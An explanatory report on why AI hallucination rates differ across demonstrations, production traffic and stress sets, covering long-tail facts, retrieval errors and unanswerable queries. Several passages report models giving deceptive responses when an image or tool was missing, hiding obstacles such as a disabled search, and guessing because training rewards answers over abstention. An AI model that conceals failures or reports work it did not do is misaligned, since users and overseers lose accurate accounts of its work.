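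In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave almost 40,000 prompts to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in April 2026. About half the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest. On average, the models invented 2.28% and 3.10% of the package names they gave on the two Stack Overflow subsets, compared with 4.79% and 5.44% on the two model-written subsets. These figures come from a version of the study that Churilov published in November 2026 after checking the names against the live registries, which lowered every model's overall rate by about a fifth.

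All five models did worse on the model-written prompts, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Stack Overflow prompts | Model-written prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03% and 3.46% | 3.79% and 4.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.00% and 2.56% | 4.56% and 5.13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.67% and 3.04% | 5.37% and 6.15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.68% and 4.15% | 4.97% and 5.70% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.52% and 1.82% | 5.37% and 6.28% |

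GPT-5.4-mini was the best of the five on Stack Overflow questions and the worst, or tied for worst, on the model-written ones. A company choosing a coding model could reach opposite conclusions depending on which prompts it used. GPT-5.4-mini also declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of prompts. The rates above exclude these prompts, and the ones it did answer may have been easier than average.

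Churilov suggests that model-written prompts differ from what the models saw in training, and concludes that rates on curated questions are lower bounds on rates in deployment. The data don't establish this, because the study does not show that the model-written prompts resemble what programmers type into a coding assistant. The Stack Overflow questions at least came from real programmers. If the model-written prompts are unrealistic, the higher rates on them are weak evidence about deployment. An assistant that looks up packages before recommending them could also have a lower rate than the study measured on either set of prompts, and the study did not test such systems.

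The Stack Overflow rates may be lower than the rate for new questions from real programmers, though. The Stack Overflow questions have been public for years, often with answers that name the right package, and models may have learned from them. Churilov also warns that the whole prompt collection, released in January 2025, may be in the models' training data. The study can't show how large any difference is.

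### Studies of deployed products

Outside researchers have also examined products already in use. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues about Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarizes patients' notes within a hospital record system. The researchers collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters in a group of seven hospitals. They used 30 summaries to develop an automated detector that split each summary into small factual units and looked for hallucinations, then checked it against physicians' judgments on five more.

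In the remaining 671 summaries, the detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units, an average of about seven out of 60 per summary. Unless the errors are heavily concentrated in some summaries, nearly every summary contains at least one.

Detector mistakes are unlikely to account for most of the 11.79%. The detector disagreed with the physicians on about 3% of units, so even if every disagreement was a false alarm and the same share held elsewhere, almost 9% would remain. However, this calculation is based on only five summaries.

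The hospital study comes close to measuring real use because the records came from actual patients and were typically long and untidy. On average, the tool drew on only 5.8% of the available notes. Yesil Science does not explain how the researchers chose the 445 encounters, so the 11.79% figure may not represent everyday use. It also gives no error rate from tests before the tool's introduction, so the study cannot show that the tool performed worse in the hospitals than in testing.

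The researchers also had the tool generate 385 summaries a second time, and only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. So a physician who finds no errors in one summary during a demonstration has learned little about the next summary the tool will produce for the same patient.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Staff labelled the responses by hand for accuracy, use of sources, timeliness, consistency and balance.

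The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. Several chatbots presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied across the whole country. Others presented outdated information as current, and one stopped answering coherently.

Full Fact tested live products, but it chose the questions itself. It asked each chatbot 22 questions a day for ten weeks and got about 1,540 answers from each, enough to show how answers to the same question change from day to day. For estimating a hallucination rate over all traffic, the effective sample size is closer to 22 than to 1,540, because asking about voter identification 70 times provides no information about the subjects Full Fact left out. The test also didn't measure how often people ask each question, so a chatbot's average score would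 not be its production rate.

### The same system before and after launch

The best evidence on whether systems hallucinate more in real use than in tests would be one system's hallucination rate measured in a pilot and again after launch, with the same definition and grader. None of these studies includes that comparison. OpenAI's closest comparisons concern faults other than hallucination.

Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI tested its models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. On a fixed set of conversations resembling production traffic, gpt-5-main scored 0.052, 64% lower than the latest GPT-4o's 0.145. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paying users. The test therefore predicted the relative improvement fairly well, but it could not predict how common sycophancy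 would be because its score was not a share of real responses.

A comparison in the GPT-5.5 card isolates the effect of the test environment. To check the method behind its harassment estimate, OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had written the original answers, write new final answers to the same kind of conversations. The rates of forbidden content and deception in the new answers differed from those in the original ones, sometimes substantially. Neither the model nor the mix of queries can explain the difference, because both were the same. OpenAI mentions that the context of a production conversation is difficult to reconstruct faithfully, and that its traffic and processing change over time.

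One category in that check was fabricated facts, which is close to hallucination. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations causes false alarms in this category, presumably because a correct statement can look invented once the details behind it are gone. A test on production queries can thus be misleading even if the queries are a perfect sample.

### Demonstration, production, stress set

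The evidence supports the view that hallucination rates are lowest in demonstrations, higher in production and highest on stress sets. The gap between demonstrations and production follows from how presenters choose queries and results, but none of these studies measured the same system in both settings. The deception tests and the harassment figures for GPT-5.5 directly support the conclusion that results are worse on stress sets than in production, and the formula above gives a reason to expect this for flagged conversations.

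Hallucination rates on public benchmarks can be higher or lower than in real use. For gpt-5-thinking, SimpleQA was harder than ChatGPT traffic, and LongFact was easier. To find out how a benchmark compares with production, a developer has to run the same model, with the same tools and grader, on both the benchmark and a sample of real queries.

As models improve, the hallucination rate on a stress set can also fall below the rate in real use. OpenAI built a harder test for forbidden content because its recent models were close to perfect on the standard one, which no longer showed whether one model was better than another. The same could happen with the support assistant. Its hallucination rate starts at 25% on a stress set made up entirely of out-of-scope queries, compared with 5.6% in production. If the developer teaches it to decline nearly all such queries and the stress-set rate falls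 to 2%, the production rate falls only to 2.8%, because the errors on rare and ambiguous questions remain.

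## Why are rare subjects answered worse?

The support assistant hallucinates in 6% of its responses to rare questions and 1% of its responses to common ones, although the manuals answer both. Researchers have repeatedly found the same pattern in real models. One cause is that the training data contain little text about rare subjects, and another is that search systems have more trouble finding the right document.

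### The long tail

The long tail consists of the many subjects that are each rarely asked about but together make up a sizeable share of queries. The query logs of the major chatbots are not public, so Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, used other measures of popularity, such as votes on the film database IMDb. They ranked the subjects in each database by popularity and divided them into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity.

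| Group | IMDb titles | Books on Goodreads |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular third of votes or other activity | 767 (0.01%) | 3,150 (2.3%) |
| Middle third | 4,113 (0.05%) | 7,304 (5.3%) |
| Least popular third | 7,536,482 (99.94%) | 126,134 (92.3%) |

If queries about films were distributed like IMDb votes, a third of them would concern 767 titles, and another third would be spread over 7.5 million. On average, a title in the first group would get almost 10,000 times as many queries as one in the second. A developer who checked the assistant's answers about all 767 popular titles would still not know how accurate it is on the third of queries that concern the 7.5 million.

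### What the training data leave out

Developers first train a language model to predict the text in a very large collection. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions.

Some facts in the collection are arbitrary, such as a person's birthday, because no rule lets anyone work them out from other facts. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 isn't arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain conditions, a base model must get arbitrary facts wrong at a rate one can estimate from its training data.

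Suppose the training data contain one billion statements of somebody's birthday:

| Times each birthday appears | People | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 million | 500 million |
| 3 | 100 million | 300 million |
| 1 | 200 million | 200 million |
| Total | 305 million | 1 billion |

The first step is to estimate how much is missing. If we remove one statement at random, the same person's birthday will be absent from the rest only if it appeared exactly once. That is true of 200 million of the billion statements, or 20%. The removed statement stands in for the next new one, so there is about a 20% chance that the next birthday statement will be about a birthday that the data do not include. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing. It divides by the number of statements, not the number of people. Two thirds of the people in the table appear only once, but they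 account for just a fifth of the statements.

The second step uses calibration, which means that the probabilities a model gives to statements match how often such statements occur in real text. Since a fifth of new birthday statements are about birthdays missing from the training data, a calibrated model must give about a fifth of its probability to birthday statements that are not in that data.

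Finally, the model cannot tell which unseen statements are true. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so a random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. About 19.9% of the birthday statements the model generates will therefore be false.

Kalai and Vempala's formal result includes some corrections. With at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ share of statements that appear once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones) − 7/√n

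where n is the number of training documents. For birthdays, the third term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, so this bound says nothing about them. It is useful for facts with vastly more false alternatives, such as who ate what for lunch, where and on which day.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, strengthened the bound and extended it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They count the questions that appear with an answer exactly once among N training examples:

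error rate ≥ (questions answered once / N) − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration. With a billion examples, the two middle terms are 0.55 and 0.50 percentage points, so the error rate on birthdays is at least 18.9% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of no more than about 20%, so the estimate is nearly exact. They expect δ to be small after pretraining, because if it were large, rescaling some of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

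Kalai and colleagues compare generating an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. They use the model's own probabilities to sort a mixture of half valid answers and half random errors, and prove that the model's error rate when generating is at least about twice its error rate when sorting. For a birthday that never appears in the training data, sorting is no better than chance, so its error rate is one half and nearly every generated answer is wrong.

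### What the bound assumes and leaves out

The bound assumes that the training data contain no errors and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when these assumptions fail. That is reasonable for errors in the data, but a different mix of questions can also lower the error rate. If a presenter asks only about the 5 million people whose birthdays appear 100 times each, the bound does not rule out a perfect score.

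Kalai and Vempala's version also assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without part of this assumption, the bound depends on the size of the training collection and becomes vacuous when the collection is large enough.

Neither version shows that every language model must hallucinate. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. The bound does not apply to it because it is not calibrated. Post-training can also make a model less calibrated, as OpenAI found with GPT-4. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

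The birthday calculation also does not apply to a model that can search, because a search can supply facts missing from the training data. If the search finds nothing useful, the model may still guess.

The bound also doesn't cover facts that appear several times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get these facts wrong, though they mention that a model may lack the capacity to store them all. The experiments show that this gap in the theory matters a great deal.

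### Accuracy rises with the number of documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "Where was Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions that had about 10 such documents and over 55% of those that had about 10,000.

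The counts are rough because only a third of the 300 documents the researchers read contained enough information to answer the question. A count of 10 documents may therefore mean three or four that give the answer. Even so, the model was usually wrong about facts it had probably seen more than once.

Kandpal and colleagues found good evidence that the number of relevant training documents directly affects a model's accuracy. Questions about rare subjects don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the rarest subjects. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the first training run, and hardly changed on those that had few.

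A model can be less accurate without hallucinating more, because it can decline to answer. Sun and colleagues asked 16 models about 18,000 questions and told them to reply "unsure" when they were not confident. The table gives results for two of the models. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model tried to answer.

| Model and subjects | Correct | Hallucinated | Unsure or no answer | Wrong when it answered |
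|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, popular | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 37% |
| GPT-4, long tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 46% |
| Llama 2 (70B), popular | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 65% |
| Llama 2 (70B), long tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 86% |

GPT-4 hallucinated less often on rare subjects than on popular ones because it declined to answer far more of the rare-subject questions. When it did answer those questions, it was more likely to be wrong. Llama 2 declined at nearly the same rate for both groups, so it hallucinated more often on rare subjects. A developer therefore can't predict the hallucination rate on rare subjects from accuracy alone, because it also depends on whether the model declines more often when it lacks the answer.

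### Invented names as a substitute for rare ones

Testing a model on rare subjects is laborious because someone has to find reliable answers to thousands of obscure questions. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) avoids this work by asking about things that do not exist, so any substantive answer is a hallucination. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names into 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They tested six models on the full set and 17 others on parts of it, using an automated grader to record whether each response declined to answer.

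The way the question was put made a large difference. The table gives hallucination rates for four Gemini models, without web search.

| Model | "Does this term exist?" | "What does this term mean?" | "What does this name refer to?" (events, places, works) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 18.9% |
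| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 30.8% |

The newest of the four, Gemini 3.6 Flash, rarely accepted an invented term when asked whether it existed, but gave a meaning for two in five when asked what they meant. It did no better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions about meaning. Those questions are closer to real use, because customers who ask about an obscure product usually assume that it exists.

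The true rates may be somewhat higher. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which the model declined to answer and found false information about something else in 11 of them.

Jung and Gonen tested whether invented names can stand in for rare ones by comparing how often eight models declined to answer questions about each. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and set of names, the refusal rate for invented names had a correlation of 0.78 with the rate for rare names and 0.31 with the rate for common names.

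This makes invented names useful for comparing how readily models answer questions about unfamiliar things. But the 41.6% is not an estimate for rare subjects, because rare subjects exist. An answer about one may be correct, and declining to answer may be an over-refusal.

### Languages with less training text

Languages, like subjects, can be rare in the training data. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (MultiWikiQHalluA), Thoresen and Smart (2026) gave five models Wikipedia passages and questions whose answers appeared word for word in the text. For three of the models, the table shows the share of answers in which an automated detector found at least one unsupported word or part of a word.

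| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

Missing facts cannot explain the differences, because the passages contained the answers. The models were apparently worse at reading or writing the less common languages. But some of the gap may come from the detector. Thoresen and Smart warn that it may raise more false alarms in these languages. Models also split Icelandic words into more pieces than English ones, which gives the detector more chances to flag something. Even so, if a company tests its assistant only in English, the result may not hold for its Icelandic customers.

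### Have larger models flattened the curve?

Early results suggested that larger models would not do much better on rare subjects. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects whose Wikipedia page views vary widely. On the 4,000 least popular questions, accuracy was 15% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 16% for one with 20 billion and 19% for a version of the much larger GPT-3. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts did rise steadily with size, but so slowly that, by extrapolation, a BLOOM model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who had the text in front of them.

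Recent models have done much better than those results implied. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated storing a fact from recalling it. A fact counted as stored if the model usually produced it when given the text before it in the original article, and as recalled if the model also usually answered each of four questions about it without the article.

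Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. When it could reason before answering, these recall rates rose to about 96% and 83%. Few responses were refusals or impossible to grade, so most failures were wrong answers.

Reasoning cut the gap between popular and rare facts from 21 percentage points to 12.5, but the relative gap grew. The model failed to recall rare facts 2.4 times as often as popular ones without reasoning, and about four times as often with it. Rare subjects therefore account for a larger share of the errors that remain.

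The test also covers only part of the long tail. Even the least viewed Wikipedia page is about something notable enough to have a page, so the test leaves out more obscure subjects, such as the battery of a discontinued appliance.

Even large models often give incomplete answers to questions that have several correct answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on 1,094 questions about rare subjects, each with more than one verified answer. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 2 billion parameters, gave none of the verified answers to 81% of the questions, compared with 8.5% for the largest, with 397 billion. The largest model gave all the verified answers to only 32% of the questions.

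A larger model may also be more likely to answer when it should decline. In Jung and Gonen's test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model explained 26% of the invented terms, and the 70-billion-parameter model explained 51%. The two are slightly different versions, so size may not be the only reason. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate fell from 23% to 8% as size increased to 14 billion parameters, then rose to 14% at 32 billion.

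### How retrieval fails on rare subjects

Retrieval helps most where the model's memory is weakest. Mallen and colleagues found that a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a search system beat GPT-3 without one on the 4,000 least popular questions. Rare subjects lose their disadvantage if the system finds the right text. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the correct Wikipedia paragraph, the models were more accurate on rare subjects than on common ones, as people were.

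Finding the answer is harder when few documents cover the subject. If a search has a 60% chance of finding each relevant page, independently of the others, it misses all of them about 1% of the time when there are five, but 40% of the time when there is only one. Kandpal and colleagues measured a milder effect, in which a standard keyword search found the answer somewhat less often for rare subjects. When only one page covers a subject, there is also no other page to check it against, which is how a satirical article led Google's AI Overview to recommend eating rocks.

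A search system usually returns its best match even when no document fits the question, and that match may be about something with a similar name. When Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 the top-ranked passage with each question, its answer changed from wrong to right on 17% of the questions and from right to wrong on 10%. Where the answer became wrong, the passage contained the right answer only 14% of the time, compared with 42% overall. Most of the answers that became wrong were about popular subjects, since GPT-3 had answered few questions about rare ones correctly without the passage. On a rare subject, a misleading passage can instead lead the model to give a false answer when it might otherwise have declined.

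Models also confuse similar names when they answer without retrieval. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, it named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title, instead of Stuart Woods. Jung and Gonen saw models replace an invented term with a similar real one and explain that term without mentioning the change, which a user could easily overlook.

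The support assistant could make the same mistake with the battery question. If the manual for the discontinued model is missing from the search results, the top result may be the manual for its successor, which takes a different battery. The assistant then names the successor's battery, and a grader that compares the answer only with the retrieved manual will find no error.

Suppose the search returns the wrong page for 10% of rare questions, and the assistant answers half of those falsely. If it hallucinates on 1% of the other rare questions, as it does on common questions, its rate on rare questions is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1% = 5.9%, close to the 6% in the example. If the search returned the wrong page for only 2% of rare questions, the rate on rare questions would fall to about 2%, and the rate across all production traffic would fall from 5.6% to 4.8%, with no change to the model.

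## What happens when a question cannot or should not be answered?

The manuals contain the answer to the battery question, even if the search misses it. Other queries have no answer in the manuals, or concern matters that the support assistant should not discuss. It should then decline, ask for a missing detail or point out a mistake in the question. But it hallucinates on a quarter of its out-of-scope queries.

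### Seven kinds of unanswerable query

| Problem | Example | How an invented answer arises |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the product's remit | "What does your competitor charge for this?" | The model recalls an old price from its training data or guesses one |
| Within the remit but missing from the documents | "Can I run the heater from a solar battery?" | The search returns pages about heaters and pages about batteries, and the model combines them |
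| False premise | "How do I turn on night mode?" (the device has none) | The question takes night mode for granted, and the model adapts instructions for a similar feature |
| Underspecified | "How long is my warranty?" (it varies by product) | The model assumes a common product |
| Missing attachment | "What does the error in this photo mean?" (the upload failed) | The question alone suggests a few likely errors |
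| Failed tool | "Where is my order?" (the order database is down) | Replies to this question usually contain a date, so the model supplies one |
| Out-of-date information | "Can I return this after 30 days?" (the policy changed last week) | The help page still has the old rule, and the model repeats it |

One cause in all these cases is that questions in a language model's training data usually come with answers, since few people publish a page to say that they don't know.

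Some of these problems can turn an easy query into an unanswerable one. Suppose an assistant hallucinates on 1% of common documented questions when its search tool works. If the tool fails on 1% of those questions and the assistant invents an answer in half of those cases, its hallucination rate rises to about 1.5%. A developer who sorts queries by their wording would not see why, because the affected questions look like all the others.

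Out-of-date pages are the hardest case for the model because nothing in its input indicates a problem. A grader that checks only the source will also miss the error. The company has to keep its pages current or give the model a way to look up the latest policy.

### Retrieval can make a model less likely to decline

A typical retriever converts the query and every passage into lists of numbers, scores each passage by its similarity to the query, and returns the few with the highest scores. The scores only rank the passages against each other, so even the top passage may be useless. For example, a customer who asks about a competitor's prices may get an answer drawn from five passages about the company's own prices.

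*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passages that are merely relevant from those that are sufficient, which contain enough information to give a plausible answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) uses the example of a question that asks which famous laboratory housed the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage about what a 404 error means and what causes it is very relevant but not sufficient, because it doesn't name a laboratory.

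A passage can be sufficient and still be wrong, because an evaluator judges sufficiency without knowing the true answer. The sufficient passage in the example puts the room at CERN, the physics laboratory where the web began. Robert Cailliau, who helped develop the web there, has called that story a myth.

Joren and colleagues retrieved the top five passages for every question in HotPotQA, one of the benchmarks they used. According to their automated rater, the passages were sufficient for only about 44% of the questions.

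The researchers labelled 115 difficult questions and their passages by hand to see what models do when the passages are insufficient. The passages often included text closely related to the question that did not answer it. The first three columns of results below cover the 52 questions with insufficient passages.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Hallucinated | Hallucinated with sufficient passages |
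|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 14.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 12.7% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet hallucinated about 11 times as often when the passages were insufficient as when they were sufficient, while the rates for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash hardly changed. The estimates are rough because they are based on 52 questions. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini 1.5 Pro's 40.4% runs from about 28% to 54%. The models also date from 2024, so the results are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is now.

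Models also declined less often when given passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined all questions without passages and 18.6% with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 84.1% to 52%. GPT-4o's rate barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is intended, since a passage that answers the question removes the reason to decline.

Gemma's results are more worrying. It answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no passages, and 66.1% wrongly when given insufficient ones. The second figure covers only the questions whose retrieved passages were insufficient. Those questions may be harder, so the passages may not account for the whole increase. Joren and colleagues suggest that adding any text, even text without the answer, makes a model more confident.

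### Reasoning training and the final answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that working through a problem step by step made the tested models less likely to notice that information was missing, though it might be expected to help. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing details, outdated answers or no known answer. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. An automated grader, which was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample, recorded whether each response abstained. A response counted as abstaining if it said "I don't know", pointed out the problem or answered with suitable caveats.

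Abstention rates for 20 models ranged from almost 100% on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from. Abstention on unanswerable questions fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics, where reasoning models are strongest. For some of these tests, the researchers deleted everything before the final question from ordinary problems. The reasoning models often made up the deleted information and solved the resulting problem.

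Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed flat on one dataset and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed, so longer reasoning does not always have this effect.

The likely cause is how reasoning models are rewarded in training. Developers commonly train them on problems with known solutions and reward a response when its final answer is right. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while declining earns 0. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this explanation in Tülu 3, a model whose developers published versions from each stage of training. Abstention generally improved in the earlier stages of post-training but dropped after the stage that rewarded verifiably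 correct answers.

The models often expressed doubts in their reasoning that they left out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to decline the unsolvable ones. More knowledge would not help in such cases, but training the model to report its doubts might.

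### Missing images and broken tools

OpenAI tried that kind of training with GPT-5. It trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. In some tasks, OpenAI had removed an image or other input that the user mentioned. In others, it had disabled a tool or made the tool return error codes.

The GPT-5 system card compares GPT-5 with o3, the previous reasoning model. For one test, OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts.

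| Test | gpt-5-thinking | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Charts removed: deceptive responses | 9% | 87% |
| Browsing tool broken: deceptive responses | 11% | 61% |
| Impossible coding tasks: deceptive responses | 17% | 47% |
| AbstentionBench: unanswerable questions on which the model abstained | 53% | 44% |

The improvement was large on the tests that resembled the training tasks and modest on AbstentionBench, where gpt-5-thinking still failed to abstain on 47% of the questions where it should have. OpenAI also made other changes between the two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this training. But it suggests that a model can learn to report a missing image without becoming much better at spotting a false premise. Developers should therefore test each kind of unanswerable query separately.

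The behaviour can also return in a later model, as it did when GPT-5.2 answered questions about missing images with integers. OpenAI says that following instructions conflicted with abstaining, and the model prioritised the instructions.

Many developers unintentionally create the same conflict in their applications. If a program prompts a model to read the total from a customer's receipt and accepts only a number, the model has no valid way to report that the receipt is missing. The developer can fix this by allowing an empty value or an error code.

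OpenAI ran a simpler test on GPT-6 Astra. It gave the model a task that would normally need a web search, but with the search tool unavailable, and recorded whether the model disclosed this in its final message. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as Astra. Because the test measures disclosure rather than accuracy, a correct answer from memory counts as a failure if the model doesn't mention the missing search. OpenAI's own products include instructions against such behaviour, but OpenAI left them out of the test, so users of those products may see fewer failures.

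Progress has been uneven since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

### Which flaws do models notice?

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil and gave them to 17 open-weight models. Some requests called for an algorithm that mathematicians have proved impossible, and others named a package that does not exist. The models wrote code with no basis in reality for 54% of the requests and refused 31%. For the remaining 15%, they gave a sound answer without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelled name.

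The study also included 91 similar requests that were possible. The models wrongly refused only one time in 1,547 responses to these requests, so they were far from overcautious and could have refused more of the impossible ones.

The kind of flaw mattered a great deal, as these hallucination rates for models of different sizes show.

| Flaw in the request | Up to 7 billion parameters | 14 to 32 billion | 80 billion or more |
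|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical impossibility or contradiction | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Plausible name for something that does not exist | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| JavaScript and Rust packages only | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Misspelled name, package from another language, or altered classic problem | 34% | 10% | 13% |

Larger models were much better at recognizing impossible algorithms, but still treated most invented package names as real. Across all models, 94% of responses to requests for invented JavaScript packages were hallucinated, compared with 14% for misspelled names of real packages. A misspelling resembles a name that appears many times in the training data. To reject a plausible new name, the model would need information that nobody has published a package under it.

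16 of the 17 models accepted a request to use `dotenv-vault-lite`, which does not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest of them, gave an installation command, configuration options and a security tip.

Most hallucinated responses gave the user no warning. In 19% of them, the model wrote that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, but still provided the code. Similarly, the reasoning models' doubts did not stop them from answering.

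MiniMax-M3 hallucinated least, doing so on 23% of the impossible requests, but its caution left some requests unanswered. On 28 of the 361 requests, including eight that were possible, it reached its output limit while still reasoning.

Dasu and colleagues wrote the requests to provoke errors, so the 54% is a stress-set rate, and they tested none of the leading closed models. The pattern of errors is more useful than the overall rate because customers who ask the support assistant about a nonexistent feature will usually ask in an ordinary way and give the feature a plausible name, much like those of the invented packages.

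### Two support bots

The best-known legal case about a chatbot's false answer began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother had just died and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after travel.

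In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The case is weaker evidence about language models than people often assume, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The question was also answerable, because the page the chatbot linked to stated the correct rule.

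The other incident is a clearer example of an answer missing from the documents. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI code editor, found that it logged them out when they switched devices. One of them wrote to customer support and got a reply signed "Sam" saying that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed. Sam was a bot, and the company had not yet worked out what was causing the logouts. Some customers said they were cancelling their subscriptions before the company corrected the reply and apologized. The bot should have passed the question to a person.

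### What remedies achieve and cost

A scope classifier is a small model or set of rules that checks each query before the main model answers and blocks those outside the product's remit. Suppose half of the support assistant's out-of-scope queries are outside its remit, making up 6% of all traffic, and the other half are reasonable questions that the manuals do not cover. The assistant hallucinates on 25% of each group. If the classifier blocks 90% of the queries outside the remit and wrongly blocks 2% of all others, the overall hallucination rate falls from 5.6% to 4.2%.

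Per 10,000 queries, the assistant gives 143 fewer faulty responses but turns away 176 in-scope questions, most of which it would have answered without an error. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of mistake costs the company. The classifier also does little to catch questions that the manuals don't answer, because a question such as how to run a heater from a solar battery looks like any other product question.

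A relevance threshold can catch some of those gaps. The system discards passages whose similarity to the query is too low, and declines to answer if none are left. This works if nothing in the manuals resembles the question, but it fails on the question about the discontinued appliance's battery, because the successor's manual is very similar to the one the customer needs. A threshold high enough to exclude that manual would also exclude many useful pages.

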